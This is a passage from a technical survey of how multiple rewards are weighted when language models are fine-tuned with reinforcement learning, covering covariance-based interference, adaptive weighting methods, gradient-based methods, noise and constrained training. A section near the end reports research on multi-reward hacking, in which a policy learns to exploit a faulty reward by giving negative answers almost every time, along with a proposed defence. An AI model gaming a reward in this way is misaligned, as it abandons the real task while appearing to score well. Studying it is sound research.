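Cov(rₘ, s) = w₁Cov(rₘ, r₁) + w₂Cov(rₘ, r₂) + … + w_d Cov(rₘ, r_d)

One of these terms is the variance of rₘ times its weight, which pushes the objective up. The objective falls when negative covariances with the other rewards outweigh that term. Apart from the weights, the sum of these terms is the covariance that Ichihara and colleagues used to work out how closely each reward tracks the GRPO advantage.

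Suppose a policy gives two responses to a problem equally often, one long and correct and the other short and wrong. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.6, and the step size is 1:

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 50% | 45% |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 50% | 55% |

The new probability of the wrong answer is exp(0.6) / (exp(0.4) + exp(0.6)) = 1.82/3.31, or about 0.55, so accuracy falls by about five percentage points. The accuracy reward has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.25 with brevity, so its covariance with the combined score is 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.25 = −0.05, which matches that fall. The average combined score still rises, from 0.50 to about 0.51.

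If training repeats this step, the policy writes the wrong answer 88% of the time after ten steps and 98% after twenty. The covariance shrinks from −0.05 to −0.021 and then −0.0035, because the policy rarely writes the correct answer. A covariance near zero can therefore mean either that an objective is safe or that training has already made it much worse.

The derivation assumes that training can change the probability of each response freely. Lu and Jiang prove the same law for a policy that has a separate parameter for every response and is trained with the natural gradient, which adjusts the update for how much it changes the policy's probabilities. They also show that clipping preserves a guarantee of improvement as long as it removes little of the update. In an ordinary language model, all responses share the same parameters, so the law is only a guide.

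### Nine ways of combining rewards

Lu and Jiang compared nine scalarisation algorithms to see whether a better formula avoids interference. Five work on the rewards: Linear, which uses fixed equal weights; Dynamic, which adapts the weights during training; a Lagrangian method; Tchebycheff scalarisation, which concentrates on the objective furthest behind; and PAMA. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine the objectives' separate gradients.

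The main experiment used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a fifth held out for testing. Each of the three rewards was 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a final answer in the expected box and some sign of step-by-step structure, such as two list items or two words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required a response shorter than the running average of all training responses.

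Lu and Jiang counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than the usual noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another objective improved after that peak. They chose the 15% threshold after seeing a gap in their data. Models trained on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of their range, while models in the same comparison trained on all three rewards lost 23% to 45%. Because the definition compares an objective with its peak, accuracy can suffer interference and still end above where it started.

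They ran the nine algorithms and their own method, COVER, on three small models, without clipping. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, which have 1.5 billion parameters each. All ten methods showed interference on the instruction-tuned one, although PAMA reduced accuracy by only 0.04 and hardly changed the model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only Linear showed interference. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs, all but one of them on Qwen2.5 models.

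Accuracy might have fallen simply because reinforcement learning is unstable. To check, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone. Before training, its accuracy was 0.020 and its responses averaged 989 tokens:

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
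| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Some of the fall in accuracy happens with a single reward, but most of it comes from training on all three. The accuracy reward alone brought clarity to 0.893 and halved the length of the responses. The other two rewards added 0.10 to clarity and cut another 392 tokens, but final accuracy was 0.176 lower.

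The design of the conciseness reward probably makes this worse. It rewards responses for being shorter than average, and the average falls as responses get shorter, so the model always has a reason to cut more. A fixed limit, like the 4,000 tokens in the earlier mathematics training, stops rewarding cuts once a response is under it.

With equal weights, the same kind of loss appeared on other tasks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a news summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while a faithfulness score, which penalises words that aren't in the reference, rose from 0.155 to 0.794. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showed no interference. A safety dataset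 showed none either, but its harmlessness score came from a toxic-language classifier and was already 0.999 before training, so interference could hardly have shown up there.

Some of the more elaborate algorithms failed completely on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. The rewards were for following the instructions, conciseness and helpfulness, with helpfulness measured as a word count capped at 150 words. Tchebycheff ended with one-token responses and PAMA with responses of the maximum length. Only Linear, Dynamic and COVER kept all three objectives above 0.69.

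### What the law fails to flag

On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of prompts, and with equal weights it ended 0.04 below its starting value. The only other objective to decline was conciseness, which began at its maximum, and these results are so far consistent with the law.

But the covariances were almost no help in predicting the larger losses. The covariances for MATH-500 accuracy, the MBPP pass rate and XSum coverage were negative on fewer than 2% of prompts, and all three were positive on average. Lu and Jiang explain this by saying that the law describes only one update at a time. That can't be the whole explanation, because a long series of small gains should add up to a gain.

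Another possible cause is that what the policy learns on some prompts carries over to others. When all the sampled answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, accuracy doesn't vary, so only brevity and clarity affect the update. If the policy learns to write less from these problems and then writes less on harder ones, accuracy can fall even if no single prompt shows a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang did not test this. They measured the angles between the objectives' gradients on three models and found them mostly neutral or slightly aligned, so the usual test for conflicting objectives, which checks for gradients that point in opposite directions, would also have missed the interference.

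### Why some models escape

Interference can also occur in larger models. When Lu and Jiang trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from a starting value of 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500. Qwen3's responses shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while the other models' ended at around 100. These results suggest that a model keeps its accuracy if it stops shortening its responses before it removes reasoning it needs, but they don't explain why Qwen3 stopped earlier.

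Lu and Jiang look for the cause in the shape of the training problem. Their analysis uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the average combined score is far below its best possible value. Training then can't get stuck at a poor policy, because the gradient vanishes only at the best one. The strength of the condition depends on a number μ, which is larger when:

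- the policy already gives the best response a high probability
- that response has a high combined score
- the parameter changes that would make each of its tokens more likely reinforce each other

If μ is too small, training may stall at a policy that satisfies only the easy objectives.

The proof assumes that one response beats all others by a margin, that no token's probability gets too close to 1, and that the parameter changes for different tokens point in similar directions. On MATH-500, many responses can earn all three points, so there is no single best one. Also, even with every other quantity at its most favourable, μ is positive for a 400-token response only if the policy gives that exact sequence a probability above about 9%, and most responses of that length are far less likely.

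Nobody has measured μ for these models, because calculating it takes too much computation. Lu and Jiang tried a training method based on aligning token gradients, but it didn't produce the gains they wanted. The condition also covers only the combined score, so a model can satisfy it and still lose accuracy. The difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 still has no tested explanation.

### Raising a weight when its covariance drops

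COVER, short for Covariance-floor Enforced Reweighting, turns the covariance law into a controller. For each objective, it measures the covariance between the reward and the advantage after clipping, averages it over the prompts in the batch and keeps a running average across batches. The developer sets a target for each objective, and the controller raises the objective's weight when the running average falls short:

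deficit = max(0, target − running average)

new weight = old weight × exp(learning rate × deficit)

COVER never lowers a weight, although an objective's share of the total falls when other weights rise. If every covariance meets its target, COVER is the same as a fixed weighted sum. A positive target lets COVER raise weights before a covariance turns negative.

These are the results for different accuracy targets on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base:

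| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final conciseness | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Linear) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The improvement from 0.358 to 0.435 requires the highest target and reduces conciseness somewhat. The running average normally lies between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reaches a target of 0.20 or more, and the controller raises the accuracy weight at every step regardless of accuracy. At those targets, COVER is close to a fixed schedule that shifts weight to accuracy. A constant but heavier accuracy weight might work as well, but Lu and Jiang don't report that comparison for MATH-500.

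COVER scored 0.714 on instruction following (IFEval), against 0.676 for a run that fixed the weights at COVER's averages. The COVER paper takes this as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. But the fixed-weight run scored higher on helpfulness, 0.764 against 0.729, so the two runs may have traded off instruction following and helpfulness differently.

COVER helped most when an objective declined gradually. On MBPP it cut the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. It didn't help on GSM8K, where accuracy ended at 0.830 with COVER and 0.848 with equal weights. The controller still raised the accuracy weight on 77% of steps there, because the covariance shrinks both when an objective declines and when it has stopped improving, and COVER can't distinguish the two.

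The controller did not prevent the decline on XSum, where coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps. In that time, the controller had raised coverage's share of the weights only from 33% to 35%. The best target was different again on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. A target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall in accuracy, but with a target of 0.40, average accuracy after 210 steps was 0.160, about half of what equal weights achieved. A developer would therefore have to tune the target for each model, much like an ordinary weight.

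### Removing disagreement from the data

COVER changes how much each reward counts, while *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) changes which responses the policy learns from. The paper studies DPO and traces the conflict between objectives to the preference pairs used in training. Developers usually build a preference dataset for one objective, so the preferred response may be worse on another. In HelpSteer2, a dataset for helpfulness, the preferred response is no more harmless than the other in 40% of pairs.

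A pair is reward-consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every objective. This fits the covariance law because, for two equally likely responses, the covariance between two rewards is a quarter of the product of their score gaps, which is negative exactly when the rewards rank the responses in opposite orders. The filter would remove the pair in the worked example above.

Xu and colleagues started from a model already trained to be harmless and then trained it for helpfulness on different parts of a dataset:

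| Training pairs | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Whole dataset | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only pairs that disagree | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only pairs that agree | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the pairs where the objectives agree preserved harmlessness but gave only a fifth of the helpfulness gain. To recover more of that gain, the method samples several new responses to each prompt, adds the original two and scores them all with a separate reward model for each objective. Among the pairs in which one response scores higher on every objective, it selects the pair with the largest gap on the objective being trained. The first version of the paper reported that this improved the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate by an average of 13.37% compared with training on the original data.

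The more objectives there are, the fewer pairs have one response that wins on all of them. If 15 rewards were unrelated, only about one pair in 16,000 would. Real rewards agree more often than that, but when *STAGE* (2026) applied a strict version of the filter to 15 objectives, with 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, fewer than 2,000 training examples remained.

Filtering also removes the examples from which the policy could learn what to do when objectives conflict. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses which pairs to label, and for which objective, by estimating how much each label would change the policy. A version with the same labelling budget that skipped every pair on which objectives disagreed had a lower average reward than the full method in all nine combinations of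 three models and three datasets. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness, conflicting pairs made up 50% to 60% of those the full method selected.

The proposed explanation concerns pairs of responses on which the objectives disagree. If one objective favours the first response and another favours the second, the policy can't agree with both, so at least one label will always push it to change. A pair on which the objectives agree stops pushing the policy once the policy agrees too. This argument doesn't show that the push from a conflicting pair is useful, since the labels for the two objectives may cancel out. The experiment is stronger evidence, although the same reward models supplied the labels and measured the results.

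How a method handles disagreement between objectives seems to matter as much as the amount of disagreement in the data. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) examined examples on which helpfulness and honesty disagree. Ordinary DPO, which uses one output layer for both preferences, lowered the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07. A model with a separate output layer for each objective raised them to about 0.61 and 0.35 when it combined the layers.

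In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses it is trained on, so filtering once before training can't remove the conflicts between rewards. *GD²PO* (2026), which filters conflicting rewards during training, found that the conflicts came early and soon faded on some models, but lasted longer or peaked later on others. Conflicts between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training.

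## Can the weights be adapted during training, and does noise mislead them?

COVER is one of several methods that change the weights while the model trains. Others set the weights from how much each reward varies or from the gradients of the separate objectives, and one scales the whole reward according to progress along the Pareto front. These methods can help when some objectives are easier to learn than others. But none of them checks whether a reward is accurate, so a reward that varies because of errors can look like one the model can still learn a lot from.

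### Weighting by relative spread

A policy can master one reward well before another, as the tool-calling run in *SAW* showed. Once nearly every response earns the mastered reward, the remaining differences in that reward may be due to chance, and GDPO enlarges them because it normalises each reward separately.

The paper illustrates this with four responses. On a nearly mastered reward, the first two differ from the average by only 0.05 in opposite directions. On a reward that the policy has just begun to learn, only response 1 scores above the rest. The table gives the normalised rewards and their totals before GDPO's batch step:

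| Response | Nearly mastered reward | Newly learned reward | GDPO total | GDPO total with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.41 | +1.73 | +0.32 | +3.33 |
| 2 | +1.41 | −0.58 | +0.84 | −1.07 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.13 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.13 |

With GDPO alone, response 2 comes out on top because of a difference that may mean nothing. SAW, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, corrects this by weighting each reward by its coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean:

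CVₖ = std(rₖ) / mean(rₖ)

weight of reward k = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CV_d)

The last column of the table assumes that the nearly mastered reward averages 0.95 and that the four responses are the whole batch. The two CVs are then 0.04 and 1.73, so the nearly mastered reward gets about 2% of the weight. With GDPO, SAW also multiplies the weights by the number of rewards, which keeps the total at its usual size. SAW is a heuristic and has no convergence guarantee.

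The CV is meaningful only when the mean is positive, so SAW first shifts any reward that can be negative. For example, tool-calling correctness runs from −3 to 3, so SAW adds 3 to it. The shift raises the mean and shrinks the CV, so a reward's weight depends partly on the lowest score its designer allowed.

For a reward of 0 or 1 that the policy earns with probability p, the CV is √((1 − p)/p). SAW therefore gives the most weight to the reward the policy earns least often. This is a problem if another reward's failures are rare but serious. A safety reward that the policy earns 99% of the time has a CV of 0.10, so it would get only 9% of the weight next to a correctness reward earned half the time. If the safety rate fell to 90%, the safety reward's share would rise to 25%, but safety failures would already be ten times as common.

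The main test of SAW used the Berkeley tool-calling benchmark and two Qwen2.5 models. The gradient-based weights in the table come from a method by Lu, Wang and colleagues, described below:

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Seconds per step, 1.5B | Seconds per step, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 69 | 119 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 70 | 122 |
| GRPO with gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 180 | 344 |
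| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 72 | 124 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 73 | 125 |
| GDPO with gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 186 | 357 |

SAW combined with GDPO scored highest at both sizes and added almost no time, but the gains are small. The benchmark has 3,331 cases, so a score near one third has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than most of the differences between methods. Comparing methods on the same cases makes the estimated differences somewhat more precise, but the four runs behind each average repeat only the evaluation, not the training. The 3B result also conflicts with the GDPO paper, in which GDPO beat GRPO at that size.

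SAW also helped on Reddit summaries, which a Gemini model scored out of 20 for quality and conciseness. The 1.5B model's summaries scored 14.69 before training, 18.20 with GRPO, and 18.80 with GRPO and SAW. With GDPO, they scored 18.80 without SAW and 19.07 with it. The same Gemini model supplied the training rewards, so these scores can't show whether the summaries got better or only suited that judge.

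### A variance weight that cancels

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, normalise each reward separately and then weight it by its standard deviation within the group. They present this as raising informative rewards and suppressing noisy ones. But normalising had divided each reward by its standard deviation, so multiplying by the same number puts the original spread back:

DVAO advantage = (total reward − group mean) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + … + w_dσ_d)

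Like CorrGRPO, DVAO changes only the number that GRPO divides by, so it ranks the responses in a group as GRPO does, and each reward keeps the same share of the total. DVAO's denominator stays large as long as the separate rewards vary, which avoids GRPO's inflated advantages when rewards conflict.

That change may still be useful. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy and kept 99.9% of its responses within the length limit, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% when trained with GRPO on the summed rewards. The 8B model reached 47.5% accuracy with DVAO and 46.3% with GRPO, but 52.6% when trained on accuracy alone.

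In the same experiment, GDPO reduced accuracy from 25.8% to 13.4% on the 4B model and from 33.3% to 14.7% on the 8B model. Normalising the rewards separately without GDPO's batch step raised accuracy to 38.8% and 45.4%. In the GDPO paper, however, training sometimes failed without the batch step, so implementation details may matter as much as the choice of method.

### Scaling rewards by progress

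A different approach by Lu, Wang and colleagues uses the hypervolume. After each training step, they test the model on a validation set and calculate how much its scores add to the hypervolume of the best results so far. They then multiply every reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(hypervolume contribution)

The multiplier is 0.5 if the model hasn't extended the Pareto front, and it approaches 2 for a very large contribution. In the earlier hypervolume example, version S added 0.02, which would give a multiplier of 0.53. The multiplier applies to every response in the next batch, not only to good ones. The developer's weights stay fixed, so the method changes the size of the reward but not the balance between objectives.

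With standard GRPO, the multiplier should have no effect, because doubling every total in a group also doubles the group's standard deviation, and the two cancel. Lu, Wang and colleagues report results for GRPO but don't discuss this. With an accuracy weight of 0.5, the front averaged 85.0% accuracy and 619 tokens with the multiplier, compared with 83.2% and 701 tokens without it. If their code normalises in the usual way, this gap roughly measures how much two equivalent runs can differ.

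The multiplier does matter in REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It acts there much like a learning rate that rises after progress. Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5% when it had the largest weight, but fell from 79.8% to 78.8% at equal weights. Both changes are smaller than the gap in the GRPO runs. The method took about as many steps as fixed weights to reach its front (65.5 versus 63.8). It also needs a validation run after every step and has no convergence guarantee.

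Random error in the validation scores can also mislead it. On 100 problems, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 83% of the time has a standard error of nearly 4 points. If that model scores 87% by luck, it receives a bonus and the score stays in the record, so a later model that really reaches 86%, with its other scores unchanged, receives none.

### Weights from gradients

Lu, Wang and colleagues also propose a method that calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each objective and updates the weights from them:

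Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_d)

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(learning rate × Iᵢ / μ)

The constant μ controls how quickly the weights change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the other objectives' gradients. When Qwen3-8B was trained for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, the conciseness weight soon fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy.

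With GRPO, this method averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens, while three sets of fixed weights averaged 83.0% to 83.6% and 831 to 861 tokens. With REINFORCE, its accuracy was 80.2%, compared with at most 76.4% for fixed weights. The gains were smaller on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses consistently reduced accuracy.

The accompanying theorem shows that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the learning rates have a finite sum. This stops a weight from collapsing to zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are good. The method also made each step in the tool-calling test take 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, because every reward needs its own pass through the model.

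### Updates that try to improve every objective

At every step, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses the non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) explains that the resulting update improves every objective whenever some direction can, and that the algorithm stops when none can.

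Suppose a model has only two parameters, accuracy has the gradient (1, 0) and brevity has the gradient (−3, 4). The table shows how fast each objective changes under different updates:

| Update | Direction | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (−1, 2) | −1 | +11 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Conflict-averse, c = 0.5 | (0.12, 2) | +0.12 | +7.65 |
| Conflict-averse, c = 0.4 | (−0.11, 2) | −0.11 | +8.32 |

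MGDA puts 87.5% of the weight on accuracy and improves both objectives, but it gives up nearly all of the progress on brevity. It sets these weights without using the developer's priorities.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) stays closer to the average gradient. It considers only updates whose distance from that gradient is at most c times the gradient's length, and chooses the one that makes the smallest gain across the objectives as large as possible. When c is 0, the update is the average gradient. A CAGrad step can still harm an objective, as the last row shows.

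These methods aim for a Pareto-critical point, where no small change to the parameters improves all the objectives at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero there. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-critical, but so are many bad ones. For example, if a model has maximised brevity by always writing a two-token answer, its brevity gradient is zero, so the average with all the weight on brevity is zero too. The model is then Pareto-critical even if it gets every problem wrong and another two-token policy would get some right.

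*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies CAGrad to preference data. Its method, RACO, gives each objective its own preference pairs and DPO loss, so it needs no reward models. RACO starts from the gradient weighted by the user's priorities, then corrects it, capping each objective's weight in the correction at the user's priority for that objective. For example, with priorities of 0.8 and 0.2, CAGrad might assign correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7. RACO reduces the 0.7 to 0.2, which cuts the less important objective's share of the correction from 70% to 40%.

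Chen, Li and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, any point RACO converges to is Pareto-critical and has a zero gradient for the fixed-weight loss. Ordinary gradient descent on that loss has the same guarantee, since a zero weighted gradient is exactly the condition for being Pareto-critical. RACO may find a better point, but the theorem doesn't show that it reaches trade-offs that fixed weights can't. The researchers also acknowledge that the proof uses exact gradients, whereas their experiments estimate them from small batches.

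In the experiments, RACO often gave a better balance than its baselines. One dataset had 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, and in 60% of them the better summary was also the longer one. When quality had a weight of 0.8, RACO and both baselines trained Llama-3.1-8B to favour the better summaries, but only RACO also trained it to favour the shorter ones. This test measured the probabilities the model gave to existing summaries, not the summaries it wrote.

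For helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the two baselines on four models. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. At equal weights, its win rates ranged from 47% to 71%, and three were below 50%. The percentages are consistent with 166 judgements per comparison, so chance could move an even split by about 8 points in either direction.

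### What a coin flip does to the weights

A reward that is 0 or 1 at random, regardless of the response, has a Youden's index of zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that such a reward gives no learning signal on average, so an ideal weighting method would give it zero weight.

SAW would do the opposite in the later stages of training. The coin flip has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so its CV is 1. A clean reward that the policy earns 90% of the time has a CV of 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. The coin flip would therefore get 1/(1 + 0.33), or three quarters of the weight. This is a calculation from SAW's formula, not an experimental result, and the share depends on how often the policy earns the clean reward:

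| Clean reward earned | CV of clean reward | Coin flip's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 25% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 75% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 91% |

Because the policy can master only the clean reward, the coin flip's share grows as training succeeds. The coin flip obscures the useful reward, though it doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction. If every group varies as much as the whole batch, the correlation between the clean reward and the GDPO advantage falls from 0.71 at equal weights to 0.32 with SAW's weights at the 90% stage. In GRPO, it falls from 0.51 to 0.20.

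Milder noise has a similar effect. If a checker flips 20% of its verdicts at random, a reward the policy truly earns 90% of the time appears to be earned 74% of the time, and its CV rises from 0.33 to 0.59. For a reward truly earned 10% of the time, the CV falls from 3.00 to 1.69. Random flips therefore reduce the weight on hard objectives early in training and increase it on nearly mastered ones later.

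Other rules based on variance have the same weakness. *ODRPO* (2026) weights each threshold of a graded reward by 4μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average at that threshold. The weight is largest at μ = 0.5, so a threshold decided by a coin flip would get the most weight. DVAO keeps GRPO's balance, so the correlation with the clean reward would be 0.51.

Noise affects gradient methods differently. The coin flip's true gradient is zero, but an estimate from a limited number of responses almost never is. In the method by Lu, Wang and colleagues, the squared length of this estimate adds to Iᵢ, so the coin flip can gain weight relative to an objective whose gradient is short. MGDA with exact gradients would never start training. Putting all the weight on the coin flip always gives a combined gradient of zero, so every policy would count as Pareto-critical, including the untrained one.

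In RACO, the equivalent of a noisy reward is a set of randomly assigned preference labels. The DPO loss on such labels is lowest when the policy favours neither response more than the reference model does. Random labels would therefore act as an objective that pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and RACO would accommodate it. The user's weight on that objective limits the damage.

*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) explains that sampling noise biases MGDA even when the rewards are accurate. Suppose there is only one parameter and both objectives have a true gradient of 1. The estimate for the first objective is always 1, but the estimate for the second is 3 or −1 with equal probability. MGDA's update is 1 when the second estimate is 3, and 0 when it is −1, because a mixture of 1 and −1 can cancel. Its average update is therefore 0.5, half the correct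 value of 1. A fixed equal-weight average gives updates of 2 and 0, which average to the correct value.

One remedy is to increase the batch size as training goes on, but in reinforcement learning this means generating more and more responses. *Geometry-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) instead averages the gradients over several steps before choosing a direction. Both approaches reduce sampling noise, but they can't correct a wrong reward, because averaging only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

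Replacing one reward with a coin flip and comparing SAW with equal weights could test these predictions. Neither *SAW* nor Lu, Wang and colleagues report such a test. If a judge gives varying scores to the same response, scoring each response twice would also show how much of the variance is noise, but it would not reveal a mistake that a checker makes every time.

### Rewards that the policy can exploit

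Systematic errors are more dangerous because the policy can learn to trigger them. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for any negative final answer, though only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. Qwen3-1.7B trained with MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. It solved 3.3% of the problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone.

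Fixed weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the negative-answer reward prevented this on Qwen3-4B but not on the smaller model. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the negative-answer reward varies, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels its small weight. SAW has the same problem when used with GRPO.

Li and colleagues didn't test SAW, but its formula suggests a further risk. Before training, only 0.7% of the smaller model's answers were negative, which gives the faulty reward a CV of about 12. The model solved 14% of problems within four attempts, so 3.5% to 14% of its individual answers were right, which gives correctness a CV of 2.5 to 5.3. If the training problems were similar, SAW would start by giving the faulty reward 69% to 83% of the weight. That share would fall once nearly all the model's answers were negative, but by then there might be few right answers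 left to learn from.

Their own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, counts the other rewards only when a response earns a chosen anchor reward, much like the conditioned length reward in the GDPO experiments. With correctness as the anchor, the smaller model solved 49.4% of problems within four attempts and rarely gave negative answers. To choose the anchor, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, reasoning that exploiting a flaw requires an unusual change in behaviour. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried. But a coin-flip reward gives the policy nothing consistent to learn, so it would probably change the policy even less and could be chosen as the anchor.

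## When should a criterion be a limit instead of a term in the sum?

A developer often knows what level of a criterion is acceptable but not which weight would produce it. For example, a company may be able to afford an average of 4,000 tokens per response. Constrained training uses that level as a limit, either a minimum or a maximum. It maximises one reward and adjusts the weights on the other criteria until the policy's average on each is within its limit.

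With a single limit, the task is to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold d. A cost is a score that should stay low, such as length or harmfulness. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L(π, λ) = average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

Here π is the policy and λ is the multiplier, a nonnegative weight on the cost. The goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier that minimizes it. If a policy breaks the limit, raising the multiplier always lowers L, so no reward is high enough to make up for the breach. If the policy stays well within the limit, the best multiplier is zero and the cost no longer affects L.

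The primal-dual method alternates between two updates. The policy takes a training step on the reward minus λ times the cost, and then the multiplier changes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to response length. A response's cost is the fraction by which it exceeds the token budget, or zero if it is within the budget. The multiplier rises when the batch's average length is over the budget and falls when it is under, in proportion to the difference as a fraction of the budget.

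Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens, η is 0.2 and the multiplier starts at 0.10. The last column shows the score of the 6,200-token right answer from the earlier mathematics example, which has a cost of 0.55:

| Step | Multiplier | Average length | Over budget by | New multiplier | Score of the long right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 6,000 | +50% | 0.20 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4,800 | +20% | 0.24 | 0.890 |
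| 3 | 0.24 | 3,200 | −20% | 0.20 | 0.868 |

A right answer within the budget always scores 1, while the pressure to write less grows until the average length drops below the budget, and then eases. In practice, the multiplier that sets this pressure changes more slowly; Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01.

If λ stayed fixed, this would be an ordinary weighted sum. With a KL penalty, fixing λ at its final value would in theory produce the same policy. The practical advantage of a limit is that nobody has to guess that value in advance.

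### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were among the first to train a language model this way, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

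The cost model was trained on both the rankings and the safety labels. It scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero, so zero is a natural threshold. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no such threshold.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new labels in each and adding prompts from deliberate attacks in the last two. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness in human comparisons, equivalent to a win rate of about 89% against the original.

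These gains come from the new data as well as the limit. To isolate the limit, the researchers trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's judgement, weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. The comparison shows how much trial and error choosing a fixed weight can take, but it doesn't prove that a changing multiplier beats the best fixed one, because a weight between 2 and 5 might have done better.

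### Capping a reward where it stops being useful

A limit can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward's proxy point as the value above which raising the reward makes true quality worse.

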